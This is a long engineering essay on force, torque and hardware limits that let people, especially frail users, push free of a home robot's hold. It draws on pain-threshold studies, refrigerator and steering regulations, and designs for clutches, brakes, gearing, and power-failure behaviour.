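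Pain thresholds varied widely between people. At the chewing muscle the median was 15 N, and the middle 80% of participants ranged from 9 to 26 N. At the pad of the index finger the median was 58 N, and the middle 80% ranged from 35 to 102 N. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference. The 12,047 measurements caused only 16 bruises, and DGUV concluded that pain thresholds are a safe limit for clamping healthy people, but warned against readily applying the results to sick people.

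The probe was small, and the same force hurts less when applied through a wide, soft surface, so ISO/TS 15066 limits force and pressure separately. For quasi-static contact, its 2016 edition permits up to 65 N on the face, 110 N on the abdomen, 140 N on the hand and 160 N on the forearm. According to Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, most of the limits in that edition were provisional because the committee lacked a complete set of verified limits. By then, the institute had completed three studies to refine them.

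The contact limits are now part of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) explains that the revision absorbed the content of ISO/TS 15066. The limits are in part 2, ISO 10218-2:2025, which covers complete robot applications, not just the robot. The standard is for factories, but an engineer looking for a force limit for a home robot would probably start there.

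None of this research measured whether anyone could get away, and the method more or less ruled it out. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* explains that the researchers fixed each body point rigidly in a test jig. This makes it easier to press on the same spot each time, but it prevents participants from showing how hard they would pull to get free. The pressing also stopped when participants signaled that it hurt, an option the woman may not have.

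Padding makes a robot's hold more comfortable but no easier to escape, so it widens the gap between the force that traps a person and the force that hurts. If the home robot presses on the woman with 80 N through a soft pad of 40 cm², the average pressure is 2 N/cm². The lowest peak pressure that DGUV quotes, for the most sensitive tenth of participants at the chewing muscle, is 34 N/cm². Comparing an average with a peak is rough, but the margin is more than tenfold.

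Aging probably does the same. If the pain threshold hardly changes with age, a limit based on pain will be about as high for an old person as for a young one, although the old person is usually weaker. (The Mainz participants were all 66 or younger, so this is an extrapolation for a woman of 80.)

### How hard people can push

Strength is harder to tabulate than pain because it depends so much on posture. Das and Wang, in *Isometric Pull-Push Strengths in Workspace*, measured how hard people could push and pull against a fixed object. The men's strongest pull was 400 N, both sitting and standing, and the women's was 222 N sitting and 244 N standing. Both groups pulled hardest with the arm stretched straight up above the shoulder, but a robot is unlikely to be there when someone is trying to get out of an armchair. Even in that posture, the women's pull was below the roughly 290 N needed to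 slide the braked home robot across the floor.

There is little data on children's strength. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) reviewed it when planning a strength study of about 1,000 children under six. One earlier study tested 45 children aged two to four. Their strongest movement was straightening the knee, which averaged about 40 N. Within each year of age, the standard deviation was about 40% of the mean, or 16 N. If strength follows a bell curve, one child in twenty would straighten the knee with less than about 14 N (40 − 1.645 × 16).

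The same review describes a British government study from 2000 that is closer to what a home robot's designers need, because it covered ages 2 to 90 and included pushing, pulling and twisting. But it had only 150 participants, 17 of them aged 2 to 5, so it can't have included many women of 80.

Force limits for a robot used by one person can be based on that person's strength instead of on averages. Whoever sets up the home robot could use a hand-held force gauge to measure how hard the woman can push in each posture where the robot might touch her. In this illustration, she pushes with 95 N when she stands with her back against the kitchen counter and with 60 N from her armchair. When she is tired in the evening, she manages only 40 N from the same chair.

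The robot shouldn't resist with the full 60 N, because she would then need her greatest effort every time. Strength tests measure maximum effort, which people seldom make in daily life. In the CPSC study, for example, children pushed as hard as they could for about five seconds while a display showed their best result so far and adults encouraged them to beat it. If the robot's resistance is limited to half her escape force, or 30 N, she can still push it away on an evening when she manages only 40 N. The choice of half is a judgment, and a more cautious team might choose a third.

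### From force to torque

With τ for a joint's torque and r for the distance from its axis to the point of contact, the force on a person is

F = τ / r

Suppose the home robot's shoulder can produce 40 Nm of torque and its forearm lies across the woman's stomach, 0.5 m from the shoulder. The arm can then resist her with 80 N. A pain-based limit would allow this, because ISO/TS 15066 permits 110 N on the abdomen. But she can push with only 60 N, so the arm keeps her in the chair.

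To reduce the resistance to 30 N at that point, the team would limit the shoulder torque to 15 Nm. If she is caught against the robot's upper arm, 0.2 m from the axis, 15 Nm produces 75 N and she is stuck again. Reducing the resistance to 30 N there would require a limit of 6 Nm. The table gives the figures for other distances. Its last column shows the heaviest object the robot could hold under each limit at arm's length, 0.7 m from the shoulder, ignoring the weight of the arm.

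| Distance of contact from the shoulder | Force on her at 40 Nm | Torque that gives 30 N | Load at arm's length with that torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 400 N | 3 Nm | 0.4 kg |
| 0.2 m | 200 N | 6 Nm | 0.9 kg |
| 0.35 m | 114 N | 10.5 Nm | 1.5 kg |
| 0.5 m | 80 N | 15 Nm | 2.2 kg |
| 0.7 m | 57 N | 21 Nm | 3.1 kg |

No single torque limit suits every contact point, and a limit that is safe near the shoulder makes the robot much less useful. Lifting 2 kg at 0.7 m takes about 14 Nm (2 × 9.8 × 0.7), so a robot limited to 15 Nm can barely hand someone a 2 kg pan, and one limited to 6 Nm can't hold a liter of milk at that distance.

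The team can recover some of this usefulness by covering the inner part of the arm so that nobody can get caught close to the shoulder. It can also have the robot carry things close to its body, since holding 2 kg at 0.3 m takes just under 6 Nm. A third option is to allow the full 40 Nm when nobody is within reach and lower the limit when someone is. This recovers the most usefulness, but a person's ability to break free then depends on the sensors detecting them.

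Several other things count against the 30 N:

- The weight of the arm. If the arm weighs 3 kg, with its center of mass 0.35 m from the shoulder, and comes to rest on her lap at 0.5 m, it presses down with about 21 N even with the motor off.
- Friction in the gearbox. With 10 Nm of friction, a motor limited to 6 Nm can still leave her pushing against 16 Nm, which is 80 N at 0.2 m. Whether a limit on the motor protects her therefore depends on the hardware around it.
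- The second arm. If both arms are in front of her and each resists with 30 N, she needs 60 N to lean forward against them, which is all she has.

A grip needs its own calculation because a person escapes from it by sliding out. If two fingers squeeze her forearm with force N and the friction coefficient is μ, she has to pull with about 2μN. At μ = 0.5, she needs 80 N to pull out of an 80 N squeeze, so keeping the required pull to 30 N means squeezing with no more than 30 N. With rubbery fingers and μ = 1, the limit falls to 15 N. The 30 N limit does little to reduce the gripper's usefulness, because at μ = 0.5 that squeeze is enough to lift 3 kg. However, the formula can underestimate the pull a person needs, because a hand is wider than a wrist and fingers that close fully around the wrist can trap it with hardly any squeeze.

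The team can check the base in the same way. If the robot releases its brakes and the woman pushes it out of a doorway, she has to overcome its rolling resistance, which for a 60 kg robot might be 12 N on a hard floor and 29 N on thick carpet (coefficients of 0.02 and 0.05). Moving it a meter in three seconds takes another 13 N. She could do this with less than 30 N on the hard floor, but would need 42 N on the carpet. The team could make the base lighter, or power the wheels to assist her as soon as she starts to push.

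Since all of these forces add up, the team would do better to write the limit as a force than as a torque. The total resistance the woman feels must not exceed 30 N, wherever on the robot she pushes and whatever the robot is doing. A tester can check this with a force gauge, without knowing anything about the motors.

### Refrigerators and steering wheels

Regulators have set such limits before, most clearly for refrigerators. American refrigerators once typically had latches that opened only from the outside, according to UL Standards & Engagement, a standards organization. CPSC's *Refrigerator Safety Act* describes how children climbed into old, abandoned or carelessly stored refrigerators to hide while playing. Those who could not get out suffocated. The Refrigerator Safety Act, which Congress passed on August 2, 1956, and whose text CPSC reproduces, prohibits anyone from putting a new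 household refrigerator on the interstate market without a device that lets someone inside open the door.

The detailed rules took effect on October 30, 1958. Under section 1750.5(a) of title 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), the refrigerator door must open with a push of at most 66.7 N (15 pounds) anywhere along the latch edge. Alternatively, the refrigerator can have an inside knob that turns with a torque of at most 0.57 Nm. The general requirement in section 1750.4 describes this knob as similar to an ordinary doorknob, presumably because a trapped child may try to turn something instead of pushing.

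Section 1750.4 also requires that the device leave the refrigerator fit for preserving food. The usual solution was a magnetic latch, which keeps the door shut against small forces and releases under larger ones. UL Standards & Engagement reports that suffocation deaths fell significantly after the law took effect. The law can't have been the only cause in the early years, because it applied only to new refrigerators and old ones stayed in kitchens for a long time.

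The refrigerator rule specifies where the push is applied, and it picks the most favorable place. The latch edge is the farthest point from the hinge. On a door 0.6 m wide, 66.7 N there amounts to 40 Nm, which happens to be the torque of the home robot's shoulder. A child who pushes in the middle of the door needs 133 N. (Force and torque are easy to confuse. UL Standards & Engagement gives the force in today's latch test as "15 lb-ft", which is a unit of torque. Taken literally, it would be 34 N at the edge of this door, about half of what the rule allows, so it is probably a slip for 15 pounds.)

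The limit of 66.7 N is also higher than the 40 N that two- to four-year-olds averaged when they straightened a knee. The rule may still be strict enough, because a child in a refrigerator can brace against the back wall and push with both legs. Finding out how much force that produces would require a test in a space of that shape, not a test of one joint. Finding out how hard a person in an armchair can push against a robot in front of them would likewise require a test in that position.

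Steering assistance is a closer precedent, because the machine acts on a judgment about what is good for the person. UN Regulation 79 (UNECE, 2019), which covers steering equipment in road vehicles, requires that drivers be able to override steering assistance at any time by a deliberate action (paragraph 5.1.6). It sets a maximum of 50 N at the steering control for overriding corrective steering, such as a nudge back into the lane (paragraph 5.1.6.1.3), and for overriding emergency steering (paragraph 5.1.6.2.8). For emergency steering, the manufacturer must also document how the system stays within this limit.

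The limit for emergency steering is the more striking of the two, because the driver can override the system with 50 N of force even though it may intervene only when it detects a risk of collision. A home robot could similarly stand in front of the cellar stairs and warn the woman aloud, but give way if she pushes with 30 N of force. She might push past without having understood the warning, but if the robot refused to give way, she would be stuck whenever it misjudged a danger.

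Under Regulation 79, a car must also sound a warning if a correction based on lane markings lasts more than 10 seconds, and the warning must continue until the correction ends. The car must also sound a warning for a second correction within 180 seconds if the driver hasn't steered in the meantime. From the third correction on, each warning must last at least 10 seconds longer than the one before. Similarly, a robot that got in the woman's way three times in an afternoon could attract more attention each time, perhaps by alerting someone outside the house.

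The newer rules for driver assistance in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) keep this principle by requiring a means for the driver to override or deactivate the system safely at any time. They also list limits on the system's steering output as one way a manufacturer can keep the car controllable.

Neither the refrigerator limit of 66.7 N nor the steering limit of 50 N would suit the home robot. From her armchair posture, the woman could not open a refrigerator that needed 66.7 N. Overriding the steering at 50 N would take five-sixths of her strength in the morning and more than she has on a tired evening. Drivers, unlike her, have to be reasonably fit and have a wheel in front of them at a known distance. The steering limit may also stop being useful in some cars. GlobalAutoRegs lists a January 2026 proposal to amend Regulation 79 so that authorities can approve automated vehicles without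 manual controls. A limit on override force can't protect passengers who have no wheel to push against.

Many elevator doors and power windows reverse when they meet an obstruction, so a person does not have to overpower them to get free. A robot arm that moved back at the first touch would be easier to escape from than one that resisted weakly, but it would also back away whenever a person leaned on it for help.

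### When a push is not enough

A manufacturer that sells to thousands of households may not be able to measure every user's strength, and strength varies enough to make a general limit difficult to set. For example, if customers' escape force averages 100 N with a standard deviation of 40 N, and the robot resists with half the average, 50 N, about 11% of them can't break free even with their greatest effort. The limit has to drop to 34 N for 95% to be able to break free, and to 17 N if they should need only half their strength. At 0.5 m from the shoulder, 17 N is a torque of 8.5 Nm, enough to hold 1.2 kg with the arm extended. Measuring each customer allows a higher limit for most of them, but someone then has to repeat the measurement as the customer grows weaker.

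The woman's grandchild is a harder case. If the one-in-twenty figure of 14 N is roughly right for a push, the limit would be half that, 7 N, and no arm that is useful in a kitchen could stay below it. The robot would probably have to fold its arms and stop work whenever a small child came close.

A force limit also doesn't help someone who doesn't push. Frightened people may freeze, and a confused person may not realize that pushing would help. In the CPSC study, the researchers recorded no strength measurement for children who exerted negligible force, would not engage or did not understand what the adults wanted. This is reasonable in a strength study, but it means that strength figures come from people who cooperated. A design team also has to plan for the woman who sits still with the arm across her lap. The robot needs other ways to end a hold, such as responding to her voice and letting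 go after a set time. The force limit is still a useful backup because it works even when the robot has misheard her.

The most serious objection comes from people who want the robot to help with falls. A robot held strictly to the limit could never trap someone, but it could hardly help them stand up. A woman of 60 kg weighs about 590 N, so an arm that can exert only 30 N can carry about 5% of her weight. Carrying a quarter of her weight at a reach of 0.5 m would take about 75 Nm at the robot's shoulder, five times the limit of 15 Nm.

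Much of this conflict disappears if the force limit depends on direction. A handrail can support a person's whole weight and still leave them free to walk away, because it resists only when they press down on it. The home robot could similarly offer its forearm for her to grip, without gripping her. The forearm would hold firm under a downward load but give way to a sideways or forward push. This would provide most of the support she needs to get out of a chair.

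This approach doesn't suit a fall that has already begun, when she may have let go and the robot could catch her only by closing its arms around her. Catching her would take far more than 30 N for a second or two, so the team would have to allow a brief hold that ends once she is seated or safely on the floor. The team might instead decide that this robot should not try to catch her, because a 60 kg machine on wheels that takes hold of a falling woman of the same weight may well fall over with her.

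## Choosing hardware that yields and lets go

A force limit that exists only in software stops protecting people when the software fails. If a bad sensor reading makes the home robot's controller request full torque while the robot's arm lies across the woman's stomach, the force on her depends on what the motors, gears and brakes can physically do. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), the text of ISO 13482, puts design changes ahead of safeguards because built-in characteristics are likely to keep working, while experience has shown that even well-designed safeguards can fail. A design team should therefore use hardware to enforce the 30 N limit as far as it can.

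### Joints that give way when pushed

Electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, so most robot arms have a gearbox between the motor and the joint. A gearbox with ratio n multiplies the motor's torque by n. For someone pushing on the arm, it also multiplies the motor's friction by n and its rotor's inertia by n². An arm with small motors and high gearing can therefore feel almost immovable even with the power off.

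The alternative is a larger motor with low gearing. *Quasi-Direct Drive for Low-Cost Compliant Robotic Manipulation* (Gealy, McKinley et al., 2019) describes Blue, a Berkeley research arm whose belts gear its motors down by only 7.125 to 1. Turning one belt stage from outside took 0.89 Nm, or about 1.8 N at half a meter from the joint. Of that, 0.47 Nm was cogging, the pull of the motor's magnets toward certain positions. Behind a 100:1 gearbox, the same motor's cogging would grow to 6.6 Nm, and its rotor, felt at half a meter, would seem to weigh 20 kg instead of 0.1 kg. The real difference is smaller because an engineer would pair such a gearbox with a smaller motor, but the gearbox would also add its own friction.

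Low gearing removes hidden resistance but does not cap the force. The motor's maximum torque sets the cap, and friction makes it slightly imprecise. In Blue, the actual torque can differ from the commanded torque by up to 2.6 Nm, or about 5 N at half a meter, so a team that wants to keep the force there below 30 N would need to program a limit of about 25 N.

The main drawback is heat, because a low-geared motor has to work hard to hold something still. Blue weighs 8.7 kg and can carry 2 kg continuously at about 0.4 m, but only 0.5 kg with the arm outstretched. It can hold 2 kg at full reach for a little over two minutes, and then its motors need about seven minutes' rest. This also keeps it from gripping a person hard for long, though two minutes is still a long time to be held. Blue is also less precise than a factory arm. When Gealy and colleagues sent it away and back 133 times, it returned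 to within 3.7 mm of its starting point, which is good enough for clearing a table but poor for plugging in a lamp.

A series elastic joint has a spring between the gearbox and the arm. The controller calculates the force from how far the spring has bent, and eases off if the force is too high. The spring also softens the first instant of a collision, but it does not lower the maximum force, because it passes on whatever torque the motor applies. If the controller freezes with the brake on, the woman can move the arm only as far as the spring allows. With an illustrative stiffness of 200 Nm per radian, a 30 N push at half a meter moves the arm by about 4 cm, which might free a finger but would not let her stand up. The arm also bounces on its spring, so it follows fast commands less closely.

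Tendon drives use cables to carry force from motors in the robot's body or base to the joints. This makes the arm lighter and can keep friction low. The Barrett WAM, a cable-driven research arm, is highly back-drivable, but Gealy and colleagues put its price at $135,000. As with low gearing, the force limit still depends on the motors.

The best-known home robot with tendons is NEO, a humanoid from 1X. Contrary Research reports that the founders rejected high-ratio gears early on because of their friction and inertia. NEO went on sale in October 2025, and 1X (2026) says its first year's production of more than 10,000 robots sold out in five days. In April 2026 the company still planned to make its first customer shipments later that year.

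The specifications in 1X's *NEO* show how hard it is to judge from published figures whether a person could escape a robot's hold. They list "backdrivability" as 95%, without saying what it is a percentage of. They also list a score under 250 on the head injury criterion, which measures how violently an impact jolts the head and is irrelevant to a hold. The most informative figure is the arm's payload of 18 pounds (8.2 kg), which means the arm can push upward with 80 N at the hand. The woman can push with only 60 N from her armchair. Unless the arm is weaker sideways than upward, she could not push it away while it was working at full strength.

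Sunday claims that people can safely push the limbs of Memo, its wheeled home robot, during a task. Memo is not yet on sale, and the company plans a household trial for late 2026. Sunday attributes the yielding to "compliant control", so it presumably depends on a working controller. A buyer would want to know how hard the arm is to push if the computer crashes.

### Parts that slip or come apart

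A slip clutch limits the torque whatever the software, motor or brake does. In its simplest form, a spring presses friction plates together, and they slide when the torque exceeds

τ = μ × F × r × k

where μ is the friction coefficient, F the spring's force, r the average radius of the plates and k the number of rubbing faces. Two faces at a radius of 5 cm, pressed together with 500 N at μ = 0.3, slip at 15 Nm, which is the torque that gave 30 N at half a meter in the earlier calculation. If grease lowers μ to 0.2, they slip at 10 Nm and the robot may drop a pan. If moisture raises μ to 0.4, she faces 40 N. A clutch therefore needs regular testing, and the arm loses track of its position each time the clutch slips unless it has a sensor on the far side.

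A clutch between the gearbox and the arm limits all the force a person feels from that joint, except the weight of the arm and its load. If the clutch is between the motor and the gearbox instead, the person also has to overcome the gearbox's friction.

Some factory arms have clutches for freeing people. Universal Robots' *Movement Without Drive Power* explains that each joint brake in its arms has a friction clutch, so someone can move the joint without power by pushing or pulling hard. The company doesn't say how much force this takes, and it reserves the method for emergencies and servicing. A healthy technician can probably manage it, but an 80-year-old woman in an armchair may not be able to.

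A breakaway coupling holds two parts together with magnets or a spring catch and separates at a set force. Once open, it stops resisting the person pushing against it, whereas a slipping clutch resists for as long as she pushes. The drawback is that a coupling can release by accident. If it separates at 30 N and the robot is carrying 2 kg, which weighs about 20 N, a jolt that adds 10 N drops the load. The team also has to consider which part comes off, because if the hand detaches from the arm but stays closed around the person's wrist, she can walk away but the hand is still gripping her.

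### Padding and shapes that stay open

Padding doesn't limit how hard a robot can hold someone, and its surface matters more for escape than its softness does. It is harder to slide an arm free of rubbery padding than of slick fabric, because rubber creates more friction. 1X's NEO robot has a nylon suit over a soft lattice, which may make it easier to slip free, although 1X presents the soft body as cushioning and the nylon as machine-washable. A thick, soft layer can also leave a little room to wriggle, but it makes the robot somewhat less precise because the exact position of its surface is less certain.

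A gripper's shape can make some holds impossible. Blue's gripper opens to 126 mm, wide enough to fit around most wrists, and closes with 60 N. Gealy and colleagues report that pushing it open takes at most 24 N, presumably with the motor off, so the woman could open it after a power cut. With the motor squeezing at 60 N, she would have to overcome that force as well as the friction. If her wrist is 50 mm across at its narrowest, a gripper that opens only to 40 mm can't close around it. It could still lift a mug by the handle and a pan by its grip, but not a jar or a bottle. A grandchild's wrist or the woman's fingers would still fit, so its grip force also needs a limit.

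The same approach works for the arms. Metal stops in the shoulders could keep the two hands at least 50 cm apart whatever the motors do, so that an adult could walk out between them. The robot could then no longer carry a narrow laundry basket with both hands. The stops also work only if nothing else closes the gap. In the armchair example, the chair already blocks the back and sides, so the robot only has to block the front.

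Small gaps in the robot's body can also trap people. For example, a closing elbow can catch a finger between its covers. Blue's shells reduce such pinch points, and 1X claims that NEO has none on its surface.

### Joints that carry no weight

The arm looked almost useless near the shoulder in the home robot's torque table because the figures were for a joint that both closes around the woman and holds up the load. A designer can give these two jobs to separate joints. A joint that turns about a vertical axis, like a door hinge, does not raise or lower anything, so a steady load puts no torque on it. The robot can lift with a strong column that moves only up and down, and reach sideways with weak hinges.

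If the home robot's shoulder and elbow turn about vertical axes and can produce at most 5 Nm, an arm around the woman resists her with at most 10 N at half a meter and 25 N at 0.2 m. The weight of the pan in its hand doesn't change this, because the joints need torque only to speed the arm up and slow it down. With Blue's maximum inertia of 2 kg·m², including payload, 5 Nm can swing the arm 90 degrees in about 1.6 seconds, which is quick for a kitchen.

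There are three main costs:

- The arm pushes sideways with only 7 N at full reach, so it can't scrub a pan or slide a heavy box along a shelf.
- If the floor slopes, the axes tilt and gravity acts on the hinges again. On a ramp that rises 1 in 12, a 3 kg arm with a 2 kg load needs about 2 Nm just to stay where it is.
- A straight arm pulls along its own length without putting any torque on the hinges. The robot can use this to open a refrigerator by rolling backward, but it could pull the woman by the wrist the same way. Only the grip and the wheels limit that force.

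If a strong column comes down while the arm is over her lap, it will pin her, so the arm should lift freely by hand even though the column supports it from below. Springs can help by balancing the arm's own weight. The PR2, an older research robot, used a gravity-compensation mechanism of this kind, which let its designers fit smaller motors. But springs balance only the weight they were designed for, so they do not hold up the pan.

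### When the power fails

When a robot's joint loses power, it either locks or goes loose. Robot makers commonly use brakes that are held open by electricity and closed by a spring, so the joint locks in a power cut. That is the right behavior when an arm is holding hot soup above a child or a care robot has lifted a patient, but it traps a person who has the robot's arm across their lap. A brake that needs power to close would free that person, but it would also drop the patient.

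The choice matters even if power cuts are rare, because cutting the power is also the usual response to a software crash. A watchdog, a simple circuit that monitors a regular signal from the computer, can switch off the motors when the computer freezes and the signal stops. The arm then behaves as it would in a power cut.

Manufacturers strongly favor holding a robot in place over letting it go limp, as large arms show. According to Universal Robots' *Safe Brake System*, the UR20 and UR30 check that their brakes have engaged before switching off the motors, including after an emergency stop. If the brakes have not engaged, the motors hold the arm still until an operator powers it down in a controlled way. This prevents a heavy arm from falling on someone. But a person already pinned under the arm could press the emergency stop and remain pinned, because the motors would hold the arm in place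 even if the brakes did not.

#### Releasing the brakes by hand

Factory manuals give detailed instructions for freeing trapped people. *Freeing a person caught by the robot*, a chapter in one manual, tells rescuers to press the emergency stop and then push by hand any axis that has no brake. If an axis has a brake, they have to release it first, and the manual warns that a vertical axis will then slide down. *Emergency safety information* adds that releasing the brakes requires electricity, from the controller or an external supply, and that only small robots are light enough for people to move. Rescuers may need an overhead crane for larger ones. A chapter of the same name in another manual warns that the axes may move very quickly when the brakes open.

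The Panda research arm has openings for an unlocking tool. Franka Emika (2018) tells users to keep the tool within immediate reach during trial runs and never to leave it in the arm.

These methods work best when someone else who has read the manual is present. The woman may be alone, and the gripper may be holding the hand she needs for the tool. A home robot that relies on manual release should have a purely mechanical release that she can reach while being held, such as a cord along the inside of each forearm. However, she might pull the cord while leaning on the arm, and on a confused day she might not pull it at all.

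#### Letting the joint slip

A brake with a clutch may have no setting that both holds the load on a weight-bearing joint and yields to a strong push.

Suppose the home robot's shoulder raises and lowers the whole arm. With the 3 kg arm from the earlier example and a 2 kg pan at 0.7 m, gravity puts a torque of about 24 Nm on the shoulder, so the clutch has to hold at least that much. If the pan is gone and the arm comes to rest on her lap, half a meter from the shoulder, she has to lift the arm's weight and also make the clutch slip. That takes about 34 Nm, or 69 N at that distance, which is more than the 60 N she can exert.

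If springs balance the arm's weight, the clutch has to hold only the pan, which takes about 14 Nm. She can then lift the empty arm with 28 N, just inside the limit. If the robot is still holding the pan, she needs 55 N.

#### Opening with stored energy

A spring can also open the hand when the power fails, but the hand will then drop whatever it is carrying. The motor closes the fingers against the spring, so to squeeze with 30 N against a 10 N spring, it must produce 40 N. A damper, like the one that makes a door close slowly, could spread the opening over three seconds and give the woman time to put her weight on her feet.

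A spring in the fingers is not enough to raise a robot arm off her lap, but raising it takes little energy. Lifting 3 kg by 0.3 m takes about 9 joules, and an AA battery contains roughly a thousand times that. A small backup battery could therefore finish a movement such as lowering her into the chair. This would help if the main battery went flat but not if the controller crashed, because the movement still needs working electronics to direct it.

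#### Different behavior for each joint

No single rule suits the whole robot, so the team can decide part by part. This is one possible scheme for the version with a lifting column, in which one balanced wrist joint tilts the hand:

| Part | When the power fails | Who or what benefits | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting column | Locks; a hand crank lowers it | Someone leaning on the arms | The arms stay at the height where they stopped |
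| Shoulder and elbow hinges | Swing freely | Someone between the arms | Sideways support for someone unsteady |
| Wrist tilt | Holds, but slips under a firm push | The pan in the hand | A hard knock can spill the pan |
| Gripper | Opens over three seconds | Someone whose wrist is in it | Whatever it was carrying |
| Wheels | Roll freely on level floors | Someone behind the robot in a doorway | A steady base for someone leaning on it |

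The last row conflicts with the first. A locked column is little use to the woman if the robot rolls away from under her hands. One answer is a mechanical latch that the robot sets before each transfer and releases afterward. If power fails, the wheels lock if the latch is set and go free if it isn't. The robot therefore makes the choice while it is working normally, and the hardware only has to carry it out.

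If a robot stops while holding a patient above the bed, locking is right for the first few seconds because it keeps the patient supported, but it leaves them trapped until somebody brings them down. The robot also needs a valve or crank that lowers the lift slowly without power, within reach of the patient or a carer.

### Robots that fall when they let go

A legged robot that has to keep balancing needs power to stay upright, whatever brakes it has. In ZDNet Korea (2026), Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, distinguishes these "dynamically stable" robots from "statically stable" ones, which stay upright without power. A planned ISO standard will cover dynamically stable robots.

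Cutting the power to such a robot while it is holding someone makes it fall. NEO weighs 30 kg. If its center of mass drops 0.7 m, the fall releases about 206 joules, about 27 times the energy of the home robot's bump at half a meter per second. If its arm is around the woman, it may pull her down with it. The safe response is to let go, step back and kneel, but that requires power, sensors and a working balance controller, so the robot has no good way to stop if the controller has failed.

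Ordinary chores can test that balance. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report on NEO, describes an early press trial in which the robot, steered remotely by a person, almost fell while closing a dishwasher. Sunday promotes Memo as different, saying that an owner can cut its power in any state without it falling or suddenly dropping its weight. If tests confirm this, cutting Memo's power would be a much more useful last resort.

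Legs do make a robot easier to push over. If a 30 kg robot stands still with its center of mass 12 cm behind its toes, a push of about 35 N at a height of one meter will tip it forward. It would normally take a step to recover, which might move it out of the way. If it falls in a doorway instead, the woman has to drag it clear, which takes about 176 N at a friction coefficient of 0.6.

### Why a weak robot can still block a door

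Weak arms don't make a robot easier to push out of a doorway, because its resistance depends on its weight and on whether its wheels are locked. With locked wheels and a friction coefficient of 0.6, the 60 kg home robot resists a push with up to 353 N (the earlier figure of 290 N assumed a slightly more slippery floor). With free wheels on a hard floor, it resists with only the 12 N of rolling resistance calculated earlier, using a coefficient of 0.02. On the same assumptions, Memo, which Humanoid.guide lists at 77 kg, would resist with about 453 N with locked wheels and 15 N with free wheels.

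Pushing harder against the locked robot can be dangerous. If its wheels touch the floor 25 cm from its center and someone pushes at a height of one meter, it tips at about 147 N, well before it slides. The woman can't push that hard, even with her back against the kitchen counter, but her daughter might be able to. She could then topple the robot onto whoever is on the other side.

The wheel motors have to turn freely too. If each of two drive gearboxes adds 1 Nm of friction and the wheels have a radius of 0.1 m, she has to overcome another 20 N, for a total of 32 N. The argument for low gearing therefore applies to the base as much as the arms, though a low-geared base will have more difficulty crossing thick carpet and door thresholds.

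Free wheels are dangerous on a slope. With a rolling resistance coefficient of 0.02, the robot starts to roll on any floor that drops more than 2 cm per meter. On a ramp of 1 in 12, gravity pulls it downhill with about 49 N, and rolling resistance offsets only 12 N of that. After two meters it is moving at nearly 1.6 m/s with 74 joules of energy, about ten times the energy of the earlier bump.

A weak brake doesn't fix this, because the brake has to supply at least 37 N to hold the robot on the ramp. On a level floor, that 37 N adds to the 12 N of rolling resistance, so the woman has to push with 49 N to clear the doorway, which is over the 30 N limit.

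Damping is a better compromise. When an outside force turns a motor, the motor acts as a generator, and if its terminals are connected together, the current resists the movement in proportion to speed. Suppose this drag is 100 N for each meter per second. The robot then rolls down the ramp at under 0.4 m/s instead of speeding up, and a 30 N push moves it across a level floor at 0.18 m/s. At that speed, clearing a meter of doorway takes five or six seconds. The drag needs no battery, as long as the terminals connect automatically when the power goes off.

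Creeping is still unacceptable at the top of a staircase. A pendulum that locks the wheels whenever the floor tilts would keep the robot from rolling down ramps without any software, but it can't detect stairs beyond a level landing. The team would have to keep the robot from parking near the stairs, or fit a catch that drops when a wheel goes over an edge. If a doorway opens onto a ramp, the robot should not stop there, because it would either block the doorway with its wheels locked or roll away with them free.

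### Robots that people wear

A person wearing an exoskeleton or powered suit can't get away by pushing the robot aside, because it moves with them. ISO 13482 calls these robots restraint-type physical assistant robots, meaning that they are "fastened to a human during use". "Restraint" here means the fastening, and a wearer who wants the suit on isn't under physical coercion. The restraint-free type includes powered walking aids. ISO notes that users can take hold of these and let go freely, which lets them stop the assistance. The standard excludes robots used as medical devices, so it doesn't cover every exoskeleton.

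The woman can stop using a powered walker by taking her hands off it, but somebody has to undo a suit. Until then, the suit can steer her by moving her legs or hold her by staying rigid. A suit with a dead battery can also hold her this way. Highly geared knees could leave her stuck half-sitting, so back-drivable joints matter even more in a suit than in a separate arm.

Quick-release fastenings have to work under load, because a person who is struggling pulls the straps tight. Suppose a sliding pin holds a strap under 200 N of tension. At a friction coefficient of 0.2, pulling out the pin takes 40 N, which is hard for stiff fingers. A lever that multiplies the person's force by five reduces this to 8 N. Having many fastenings also slows release. Six buckles at three seconds each take 18 seconds, if the person can reach them all, while a single cord, pulled with either hand, could open all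 six.

Opening all the straps at once can be as dangerous as dropping a patient, because the wearer's knees may give way if the suit is supporting part of her weight when she pulls the cord. The cord could first let the knees bend slowly against a damper, then open the straps only when the suit is no longer carrying her. This delays her release by a few seconds, and the team would have to check that a jammed damper can't prolong the delay.

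The suit also needs limits on how far and how hard it can move her joints. Metal stops can keep it within the range she can reach comfortably. If her knee bends to 110 degrees, for example, the suit can stop at 100. Within that range, a torque limit can let her overpower it. If she can produce 30 Nm at the knee, limiting the motor to 15 Nm lets her straighten her leg against it, although the motor may then be too weak to help her climb stairs. The suit's hinges also need to line up with her joints. A hinge a few centimeters above her knee drags the straps along her skin as the leg bends and strains the joint, even at a modest torque. ISO requires manufacturers to consider how such robots fit human anatomy, which varies from person to person, when they identify hazards.

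ISO (2019) includes a worked risk assessment for a restraint-type robot, and ISO (2020) gives physical hazard tests for such robots, with pass and fail criteria. A team could add a simple test of its own by switching off the suit at several points while intended users take a step or sit down, and timing how long they take to get out of it unaided.

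## Detecting that a person wants to be released

If a robot's hardware gives way when pushed, the person still has to free herself. A robot can do more by detecting that she wants to get away and moving out of her way, but this requires a routine for letting go, and many robots only have one for stopping.

*Implementation of a Sponge-Based Flexible Electronic Skin for Safe Human–Robot Interaction* describes soft pressure sensors attached to a robot arm that swung at 15 degrees per second. The arm slowed down when a person's hand pressed the sensors with 1 to 5 N and stopped immediately above 5 N. Because that is a very light touch, anyone with room to step back could get free at once. But if the arm reached the stomach of someone sitting in an armchair, the same rule would leave it pressed against them, and they couldn't step back.

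A stopped arm can also keep pressing. Many controllers make an arm behave as if a spring were pulling it toward a target position. Suppose the spring has a stiffness of 2 N per millimeter and the target is 3 cm beyond where the arm comes to rest against her. The arm will press on her with 60 N, which is as hard as she can push from that chair, until something changes the target.

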